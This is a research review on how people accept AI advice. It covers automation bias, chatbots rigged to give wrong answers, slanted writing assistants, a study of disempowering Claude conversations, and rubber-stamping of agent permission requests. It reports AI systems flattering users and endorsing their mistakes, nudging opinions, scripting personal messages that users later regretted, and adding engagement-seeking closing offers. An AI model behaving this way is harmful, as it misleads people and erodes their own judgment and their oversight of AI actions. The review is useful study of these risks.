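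Sycophancy did not backfire either, since the more sycophantic chatbot moved people less far from their initial leaning than the ordinary one did. About a tenth of the experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that it would backfire, for example by being so obvious that users would rethink their position.

Ibrahim and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. In their three-week study, people who talked to a sycophantic AI reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than those who talked to a neutral or challenging one. But the researchers had chosen topics where the user was considering or had already taken a questionable action, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. A sycophantic AI will often advise people to do what they already had in mind, which is easy advice to follow. Someone who has decided to drop a friend, and whose chatbot agrees, will probably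 say they intend to take its advice even if it didn't influence their decision.

A study can show that flattery increases compliance only if the advice differs from what people would have done anyway. Feedback on people's own writing comes closer to meeting that condition. In a second study in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 198 people drafted two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions of the AI. Users of the objective AI added an average of 14.7 words, compared with 8.9 for the ordinary AI, 6.7 for the mildly sycophantic one and 8.8 for the strongly sycophantic one. Only the difference between the objective and mildly sycophantic versions was statistically reliable.

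So people did not ignore the blunter AI, even though participants in the other study had liked it least. It may have found more to correct, in which case the extra words reflect the amount of criticism rather than people's willingness to accept it. An AI grader that did not know which version each person had used rated the final emails about equally good in all four groups. The emails were short and fairly easy to write, which left little room for better feedback to improve them.

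Bo and colleagues' experiment with faulty machine-learning programs comes closest to measuring whether a sycophantic assistant makes people accept wrong help. Students over-relied on the affirming chatbot far more often than on the correcting one. But the affirming chatbot both sounded supportive and agreed with their misconceptions, so it gave them more bad advice to accept. The difference in over-reliance shows the danger of an assistant that endorses mistakes, but it doesn't show whether praise makes a given mistake more convincing.

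Miura and Nittono's quiz came closer to testing praise alone, because the computer challenged students' answers whether or not it had complimented them. The compliments did not make students more compliant and may have made them less so, perhaps by making them more confident in their own answers.

The effect of praise may therefore depend on whether the advice fits what the person already thinks. If a chatbot calls the baker's plan brave, she may be more likely to send the resignation letter it has drafted, but less likely to listen if it suggests that she wait a year. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same wrong suggestion, with or without a compliment, and comparing people who already leaned towards it with people who leaned against it.

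## Why do people accept an AI's wrong answers?

People accepted wrong answers from machines long before machines could flatter them. In a 1992 study by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, pilots in a simulator faced an engine fire, and an automated checklist given to some of them recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of those pilots did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist.

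### Automation bias in the cockpit

Mosier and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, called this tendency automation bias and spent much of the 1990s studying it. In one experiment, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, eighty students flew a simple simulator, some with an automated aid and some without. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft on a moving target while they watched a map and several gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, which happened 100 times over eight flights.

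Half the students also had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka warned them that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

| Events | Number | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
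| Aid stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one of them resisted all six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed every one. Students without the aid received no wrong instructions, which explains their perfect score in the third row.

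Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that these results "should set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, because it helped them with the 88 ordinary events. On average, they gave about 0.13 more correct responses per event than students without the aid when it worked, and about 0.52 fewer when it failed. At those rates, the aid would have stopped helping overall if it had failed on about 20% of events instead of 12%. Students might have checked a less reliable aid more carefully, so the true threshold could be higher.

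### Why people stop checking

Divided attention doesn't seem to fully explain automation bias, though researchers first thought it was the main cause. They reasoned that someone busy steering can't watch every gauge, so they rely on the aid. If so, a second person watching the screen should reduce errors. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which a co-pilot helped monitor the screen, and found no significant difference in either type of error. But the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so their attention was divided too. Stronger evidence comes from a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite. It found automation bias even when people had only one task, such as reading a heart trace or looking for cancer on a scan.

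People may also stop checking to save effort. *Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and her colleagues' view that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have. In an experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated computer system. They made more errors when the system gave wrong advice than when it gave none, partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake. If people skip checking to save effort, they should also accept more errors when checking is harder, and Romeo and Conti report that earlier research found this.

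A third explanation is that people think the machine knows better than they do. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck tested this in *Trust and reliance on AI* (2024) with a game in which players saw a stranger's past choices and then decided whether to cooperate with that stranger. Jovchevski and colleagues report that, among players who thought the stranger was very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

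But people can follow a machine without thinking highly of it. The students in Skitka's study underestimated how often the aid's instructions were right, guessing 82% when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses, and how reliable they thought the AI was made no detectable difference.

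It is also hard to tell whether people ignore contrary evidence or see it and overrule it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots explaining their decisions often "remembered" cues they had expected but that had not been there. A machine's answer may therefore affect what people think they saw. If so, asking them afterwards why they followed it won't show whether they ignored the evidence or overruled it.

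Some people defer to protect themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment software could predict reoffending, but preferred to use it because it reduced the professional risk of their decisions. Their doubts distinguish this from automation bias, but an observer who saw only their decisions couldn't tell the difference.

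### When correcting the AI takes work

If people accept wrong answers to save effort, they should accept more of them when disagreeing takes more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people recruited online. Participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves to control the errors. Half of the participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while the other half also had to find the right one and type it in.

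Each participant checked ten tables. To test whether early impressions lasted, the researchers made the first three AI suggestions either all right or all wrong, but this made no meaningful difference to later answers. They measured performance on the other seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

As the effort explanation predicts, participants who had to type a correction flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they spent. The extra work changed the kind of mistakes people made more than the number. Some people may not have objected because they would have had to find the right figure, while others may have looked for it and realized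 their objection was mistaken.

The type of error made a much larger difference. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the accounting rules, even though the rules were on the screen. Only 21% of participants accepted one correct suggestion that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

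A person can spot a swapped digit by comparing two numbers, but has to understand the rules to see that a correctly copied figure is the wrong one to report. Many participants may have accepted wrong figures because they didn't know enough to reject them, rather than to save effort. The percentages are rough, since each type of error appeared in only a few tables. The study also had no group that extracted the figures without suggestions, so it can't show how many of these mistakes people would have made anyway.

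### A chatbot that was secretly wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a study that included a group without AI, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where people hand over one step but keep reasoning about the problem.

In the first study, 359 people solved seven problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Of the participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen problems and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation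 each time.

People who consulted the chatbot followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Participants without AI solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones.

The 79.8% covers only the problems on which people consulted the chatbot. When it was set to be wrong, they consulted it on 52.8% of problems and never saw its answer on the rest, so they followed it on about 42% of all the problems on which it would have been wrong.

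Even on the problems where people consulted the chatbot, the 79.8% figure overstates its influence. Its wrong answers were mistakes that people often make on their own, so many of those who "followed" it would have been wrong anyway. The accuracy figures give a better estimate. If the chatbot affected only the problems on which people used it, the overall drop of 14.3 points in accuracy means a drop of about 27 points on those problems, from roughly 46% correct to 19%. The wrong advice therefore eliminated nearly three-fifths of the right answers people would otherwise have given, which is still a large effect.

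Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers by 11.7 points, from 65.3% to 77.0%. Their average accuracy rose by only about 5 points across all problems, including those the chatbot got wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident.

The study recorded people's answers but not how they reached them, so it doesn't show whether they barely thought about the chatbot's answers, as the term "surrender" implies. People rejected the chatbot's wrong answers nearly three times as often as its right ones (20.2% compared with 7.3%), so some of them were checking. Others may have read the chatbot's explanation, thought about it and found it convincing, which is easy when the wrong answer feels right.

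The second study tested whether people become less selective when they are in a hurry. All 485 participants could consult the chatbot on every problem except one, and about half had only 30 seconds per problem.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
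| Regular users' accuracy when it was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Regular users' accuracy when it was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

The change in selectivity under time pressure could easily be due to chance, although the first two rows suggest that people in a hurry could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones. Time pressure clearly lowered accuracy, partly because Shaw and Nave counted unanswered problems as wrong. Regular users, those who consulted the chatbot at least twice, solved 71.3% of problems in 30 seconds when it was right. That is far more than people solved without it in unlimited time, so it is easy to see why someone in a hurry would use it.

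### When is it sensible to defer?

Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender can be a good strategy, and their results support this. In the first study, access to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25.2 points when it was right and lowered it by 14.3 points when it was wrong. At those rates, access would help overall if the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. It was right half the time, and people with access did slightly better than people without it.

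Participants also had good reason to expect the chatbot to be right more than 50% of the time. Current models rarely fail on puzzles like the bat and ball, and Shaw and Nave had to give the chatbot hidden instructions to make it err. In the first study, people got no feedback that might have alerted them to the errors. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a chatbot is wrong about such a problem, but not how often people will be misled in practice.

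Alberdi et al. (2009) similarly argue that what looks like complacency in people using older decision aids may result from making complex decisions under uncertainty. Suppose an AI is wrong once in 100 answers, and a five-minute check catches 80% of its errors. Checking everything would take more than ten hours for each error caught, which would be worthwhile for drug doses but not for film recommendations. The baker from earlier should check her notice period in her contract however reliable the chatbot usually is, because checking takes a minute and a wrong date might cost her a month's pay.

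Jovchevski and colleagues also accept that deference can be rational, particularly when a system is much better than people at a task and they can't check its answers. The researchers distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, people don't look at available evidence that the system is wrong, which may be negligent when the stakes are high. In the strong form, they look at the evidence and follow the system anyway. The researchers consider the strong form a different kind of failure, because it can undermine people's autonomy and their duty to use their own judgment.

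Jovchevski and colleagues' main example of the strong form is a study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with and without AI. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the experts abandoned their own assessment for the AI's. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse, and Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as automation bias.

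These experts may have been unsure of themselves and deferred to a source with a good record. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's abilities warrant, however unsure the person feels. This is right in principle, but the 38 bad outcomes don't show that the experts trusted the AI too much, because anyone who relies on an imperfect source will sometimes be misled, even if relying on it is the best policy. The 29 improvements matter just as much, and a split of 38 to 29 could easily be due to chance.

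Their other example is more persuasive. A loan officer thinks an applicant with irregular income will probably repay, but isn't confident. An AI rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the AI learned from data with too few gig workers, but defers to it because it has usually been right. The AI's general record is a poor reason to trust it here, because the officer has a specific reason to think this case is an exception.

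By this standard, Skitka's students were wrong to follow the aid, because they could see the gauges on the same screen and knew that the gauges were always accurate. Shaw and Nave's participants had a better excuse. They could have checked the bat-and-ball answer by adding up the prices, but nothing about the chatbot or its explanation suggested that they needed to.

### Doctors given faulty advice

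Doctors have more reason to check an AI's answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group's recommendations had no errors, while the other's had deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

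Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The faulty advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the gap on those cases was probably about twice as large.

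The trial compared faulty advice with good advice and had no group without AI. On the three faulty cases, physicians received a misleading suggestion and also missed out on a helpful one. If they would have scored only about 60% on those cases without AI, the missing help could explain the whole gap. The trial therefore shows that trained physicians often fail to make up for an AI's errors, but not that they would have done better without it.

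*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an often-cited study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but between 20% and 46% when it was wrong, depending on their experience. The lack of a correct suggestion seems unlikely to explain so large a drop, but the study can't show how much of it came from misplaced trust.

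A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI may have relied on its suggestion or made the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) recorded the AI's suggestions but hid them from some of the doctors to separate these explanations. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors' diagnoses matched it in 56.9% of cases if they could see it and 40.4% if they couldn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many of the same symptoms evidently mislead both doctors and AI, so most of the matches would probably have occurred anyway. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, all of these matches might have looked like over-reliance.

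Faulty automated advice has harmed real patients too. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart traces that a computer had wrongly labelled as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The acceptance rate was far below the 79.8% in Shaw and Nave's study, perhaps because clinicians can read the traces themselves.

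### People who distrust algorithms

Other research finds that people trust machines too little. In experiments that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when it outperformed human judgment, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* notes that this aversion varies greatly with the task, and that even a little control over the algorithm's output can reduce it. The paper also cites research on the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's advice to a human's, particularly outside their own field.

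Clinicians vary in the same way. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a sample of mostly nurses accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations, even though they trusted the wrong ones less than the right ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classifying skin images relied mostly on their own judgment rather than the AI's. The dermatologists were working in their own specialty, so they had firmer opinions to weigh against the AI's.

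The findings on distrust and over-reliance conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments often differ in whether people know about the errors. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people an algorithm's errors before asking whether they wanted to use it. In most experiments on automation bias, people see a plausible answer and nobody tells them it is wrong. The same person might stop using a chatbot after noticing one mistake but accept others they don't notice.

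People can also get more answers wrong by using an AI too little than by trusting it too much. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people did not consult the chatbot on 45.6% of the problems for which it had the right answer. The results imply that they solved about 45% of those problems, compared with about 93% when they did consult it. If the chatbot had been right 95% of the time and people had used it in the same way, they would have missed about 21 right answers per 100 problems by not asking, and less than one because of its mistakes. But not asking isn't always a sign of distrust, since some people may have felt sure of their answer or enjoyed the puzzle.

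## What happens when an AI supplies the next step?

People who get an answer from a chatbot still have to work out what to do. If it tells the baker from earlier that her contract requires four weeks' notice, she has to decide whether to resign, choose a date and find the words. If it gives her a finished resignation letter, it has done most of this for her. The letter also becomes the default, because she will probably send it as it stands unless something in it bothers her.

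People often leave AI-written drafts unchanged. In the main study of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their opinions on political propositions, and an AI then wrote a paragraph for them on each one. Participants were asked to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, and a typical edited version was still about 96% the same as the original. Many of the paragraphs may already have been accurate, and the text had little consequence for participants. But they generally rated the issues as fairly important to them, so indifference to the issues doesn't fully explain the lack of editing.

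A draft also saves people the effort of thinking up alternatives. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with an AI stop searching their memory for ideas and instead evaluate and elaborate on those it presents. If the baker wrote her own letter, she might think to ask for six months' unpaid leave, but with the draft in front of her, she is more likely to consider whether it sounds polite enough.

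People may feel more in control when they choose from an AI's suggestions than when they have to start from nothing. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), a small study, 28 people used a chatbot to steer a feed of online content. For half of them, the chatbot opened with options to click, and the other half had to start the conversation themselves. In the first round, 13 of the 14 people who saw options clicked on them and typed nothing. Yet this group reported a greater sense of agency than the other (5.4 compared with 4.1), and 11 of the 14 people in the other group would have preferred the chatbot to start.

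People can carry out a suggested action almost at once. Copying a finished message takes a few seconds, while writing a difficult one takes longer, and the writer may have second thoughts before finishing.

### Writing suggestions and the writer's own opinions

Suggested text can change what people think as well as what they write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. These people were twice as likely as those who wrote without AI to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*). In a survey afterwards, they were also significantly more likely to say they held the assistant's opinion.

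One possible reason is that people like to be consistent. Someone who has just accepted three sentences praising social media may say they approve of it to match what they wrote. A later study suggests that this is not the whole explanation. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reproduces the abstract of two experiments with 2,582 people, published in March 2026, in which biased autocomplete suggestions moved people's attitudes towards the AI's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even when people did not accept the suggested text. Reading the suggestions may have been enough to persuade them.

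Unlike a sycophantic chatbot, which supports whatever each user already thinks, these assistants argued for one side regardless of what the writer thought. Millions of people using the same slanted assistant could therefore all shift toward the same side. But the researchers built the slant in deliberately and surveyed people after the writing task, so the results don't show how large or lasting an ordinary assistant's effect would be.

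### Personal decisions in 1.5 million conversations

Writing experiments can't show how often people hand over decisions that matter to them. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team considers a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

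The table applies these three categories to the baker and gives the rates from Anthropic's summary of the research.

| Category | How it might affect the baker | Moderate potential | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | She comes to think that new bakeries hardly ever fail | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Values | She lets the chatbot decide that independence matters more than security | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
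| Actions | She sends a letter that conflicts with what she cares about | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

To produce these rates, Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" in each category. The researchers also had AI group similar conversations and summarize each group, so they could study common patterns without reading individual chats.

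Sharma and colleagues use "potential" in the sense that a doctor has the potential to override a patient's wishes, because the doctor controls access to medicine and much of what the patient understands about their illness. Most doctors don't abuse this power. Similarly, a conversation in which Claude writes all of a user's messages to their girlfriend has high potential for distorting the user's actions, but no distortion has occurred if the messages express what the user wanted to say and couldn't put into words. A chat log rarely shows the user's values, and it usually doesn't show whether they sent the messages or what they would have written alone.

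Actions had the lowest rate of severe potential but the highest rate of moderate potential. The definitions probably explain much of this. A moderate rating covers people who regularly delegate significant but isolated decisions, while a severe rating is for people who delegate many decisions in several areas of life. The researchers assessed each conversation separately, and one conversation will seldom show that much delegation. Someone who asks for a single script in each of 50 conversations might therefore never receive a severe rating.

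The rates of severe cases are also rough estimates. Over 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Small errors also matter because severe cases are so rare. A rate of 1 in 6,000 means about 250 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the classifier wrongly rated just 1 in 10,000 ordinary conversations "severe", about 150 of those 250 would be mistakes. It could also have missed real cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

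The overall rates also depend heavily on what people use Claude for. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential in any category. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle did.

### Scripts for personal messages

When Claude took over people's actions, it most often wrote complete scripts, and personal relationships were the most common subject. In one group of conversations, users asked for help with romantic messages across 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and the timing, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. Users asked "what should I say" or "give me the script", appeared to use the text with little or no change, and came back for the next instruction.

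Anthropic stresses that users actively sought these scripts from Claude and usually accepted them with little resistance, and concludes that reducing sycophancy alone would not solve the problem. This seems right, because an assistant that never flatters anyone could still write every message a person sends to their partner.

Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values, which they call "actualized" action distortion, in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270. One summary covers roughly 50 cases in which people sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things".

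The researchers think 0.018% is probably a lower bound, because people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot. But regret doesn't prove that the AI caused the harm. A message that ended a relationship might have been received just as badly in the sender's own words, and people may find it easier to blame a chatbot than themselves.

The researchers also analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average in all three categories. Approval was below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values or made judgments that were not their own, but above average when there were signs that they had adopted false beliefs, probably because they still held those beliefs.

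The drop in approval is less informative than it looks because the researchers identified actions that conflicted with people's values partly by looking for expressions of regret, and people who regret something will rate it poorly. Someone who sent Claude's script and was happy with the result would not be in that group. The ratings therefore show that people tend to like these conversations at the time, but not how often they later change their minds.

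In the same sample, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, though the share stayed below 10%. People discussed sensitive topics more over the year, but the rates also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving feedback. As models improved, fewer people may also have clicked "thumbs down" over simple errors, leaving a larger share of ratings for personal conversations. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any single cause.

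They also tested whether training would discourage such replies. They used a preference model, which scores answers during training, to pick the highest-scoring of 32 possible replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering responses. This changed the share of disempowering replies little, so training with these scores would probably leave the behaviour roughly as it is.

### Do people follow personal advice from AI?

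In a randomized trial by UK AISI, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% returned to say whether they had followed the chatbot's advice and how they were feeling.

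| | Personal advice | Hobby conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Said they followed the advice | 75.6% | 59.5% |
| Well-being straight after the chat | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
| Well-being two to three weeks later | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

The 75.6% figure is high, but people may have misremembered what they did or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. They may also have counted things they would have done anyway, such as taking an evening walk the chatbot suggested when they were already planning to exercise more. The hobby group shows that most people report following a chatbot's suggestions even when nothing important is at issue. Since both groups talked to an AI, the trial can't show how many people would have taken the same steps without one, or after talking to a friend.

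People were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests that they were not merely doing what they had already planned, though this was only a correlation. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user, which the researchers varied at random, raised the rate at which people followed advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Telling the chatbot to give concrete, actionable advice made no detectable difference, but this was a weak test of whether people readily adopt ready-made steps because the instruction only slightly increased the number of suggestions.

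Luettgau and colleagues were concerned that people seemed no less likely to follow advice when more was at stake. More than 60% followed it even when AI graders judged that the suggested action was consequential, time-consuming or hard to reverse. But this isn't over-reliance, which requires the advice to be wrong. The researchers judged only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages potentially harmful, and a filter removed those before anyone saw them. Following sensible advice about a serious problem is usually a good idea. People also don't seem to follow everything an AI recommends. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly.

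The trial provides a little evidence on whether flattery makes people follow advice. An overall measure of the chatbot's sycophancy did not predict who followed its advice. In a later, unplanned analysis, the researchers split the measure into parts and found that people were more likely to have followed advice from conversations with more flattery. However, the people who drew the most flattery may have been keener to act from the start.

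The advice had no lasting benefit for well-being compared with talking about hobbies. People who said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions improved more than those who had not, but this was equally true in the hobby group. Perhaps people who were ready to make changes both followed the suggestions and felt better. About 6% to 8% of participants moved into the range that suggests clinical depression or anxiety, at similar rates whatever they had discussed. A single conversation may be too little to change someone's general well-being in either direction, and the benefit of useful advice about one problem might not show up in such a broad measure.

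### Offers at the end of a reply

In the trial, people had agreed to discuss a problem, and many of Claude's users had asked for a script. Chatbots also propose next steps that nobody requested. Tom's Guide's *Chatbait is the new clickbait* uses "chatbait" to mean closing offers that draw people into longer conversations, such as "Do you want me to draft a reply you can send?" People interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said their AI companions ended every turn with another question, even after the conversation had reached a natural stopping point.

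Researchers have published little on how people respond when an AI proposes the next step. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It draws on 825,000 exchanges donated by 300 ChatGPT users, who had requested their chat histories under European data-protection law. In 18.3% of exchanges, the user followed a direction that ChatGPT had proposed. In 24.6%, the user did not take up ChatGPT's proposal, and in the remaining 57.1%, ChatGPT proposed nothing. Users therefore followed about 43% of the proposals.

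In that figure, Karnam and colleagues included ChatGPT's requests for information as well as its offers of help, so a user who asked for a recipe and then answered its question about the number of guests would count as having followed its lead. Their method also depends on the user's next message, so it leaves out offers that people ignored by closing the chat. GPT-4o labelled the exchanges and was right 75% of the time in a sample that people checked.

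The share of conversations in which users followed at least one proposal rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the study period, especially after the release of GPT-4o. People may have become more compliant, but if ChatGPT made more proposals or conversations grew longer, users would also have had more chances to follow one.

Other studies report very different figures because they count different things. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) counted only proposals about what the assistant itself would do next, and found 395 in 9,410 replies from public chat logs. It notes that conversations often moved on without the user explicitly agreeing, which makes it hard to tell consent from indifference. *WaLLM* (2025) describes an AI service on WhatsApp that suggested follow-up questions. When suggestions were available, users chose one as their next action only 4.3% of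 the time. Of the suggestions they chose, 89% were among the first two, which the service displayed by default.

None of these studies compared the same assistant with and without closing offers, so they can't show whether the offers lead people to do things they otherwise wouldn't. *Is That Clear?* (2026) gives some reason for concern, though it tested questions asked before an answer. People who answered an AI's clarifying questions spent less time checking its response and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it broke one of their requirements. They were also more satisfied and thought the response fitted their needs better. They may have assumed that the response would reflect what they had told the AI. A closing question such as "Shall I make it more formal?" could have a similar effect, but that remains untested.

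### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents carry out tasks themselves, for example by editing files or running commands on a user's computer. The user may only have to click "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approved 97% of requests for permission to take an action, but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented.

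Like other acceptance rates, 97% doesn't prove that people were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe. A plan also gives people more to disagree with, and rejecting one may just mean asking for a different approach. But the number of requests could lead people to stop reading them. A programmer may see one plan in an hour but dozens of permission requests, many for harmless commands like listing the files in a folder.

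To test how carefully people read the requests, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a programming study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% did when it came after 50 or more requests.

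In the post, Anthropic argues for replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so the company had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and people might look more closely when a mistake could delete their own work. Even so, most testers approved a command the researchers considered obviously dangerous. The fall from 17% to 5% fits the idea that repeated approval becomes a habit, although testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the others in how fast or carefully they worked.

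Many users stop approving individual actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent somewhat more often, which suggests that some of them had switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This saves a lot of clicking, but it works only if the user notices a problem before the agent does something they can't undo.

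## Do weeks of use create dependence or erode skill?

If the baker from earlier spent every evening for a month asking a chatbot about her business and family, she might come to prefer its advice to her sister's, or get worse at judging a lease by herself. Social dependence and loss of skill need separate evidence, because either can happen without the other.

### What people want from friends and what AI supplies

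Ibrahim and colleagues found that people want understanding and reassurance more from someone close to them than from an AI, and that a sycophantic AI supplies more of both than a neutral one. In the first of their studies, with 228 people, the difference between what people wanted from someone close and from an AI was 0.77 standard deviations for understanding, 0.64 for reassurance, and 0.29 for certainty about what to do next.

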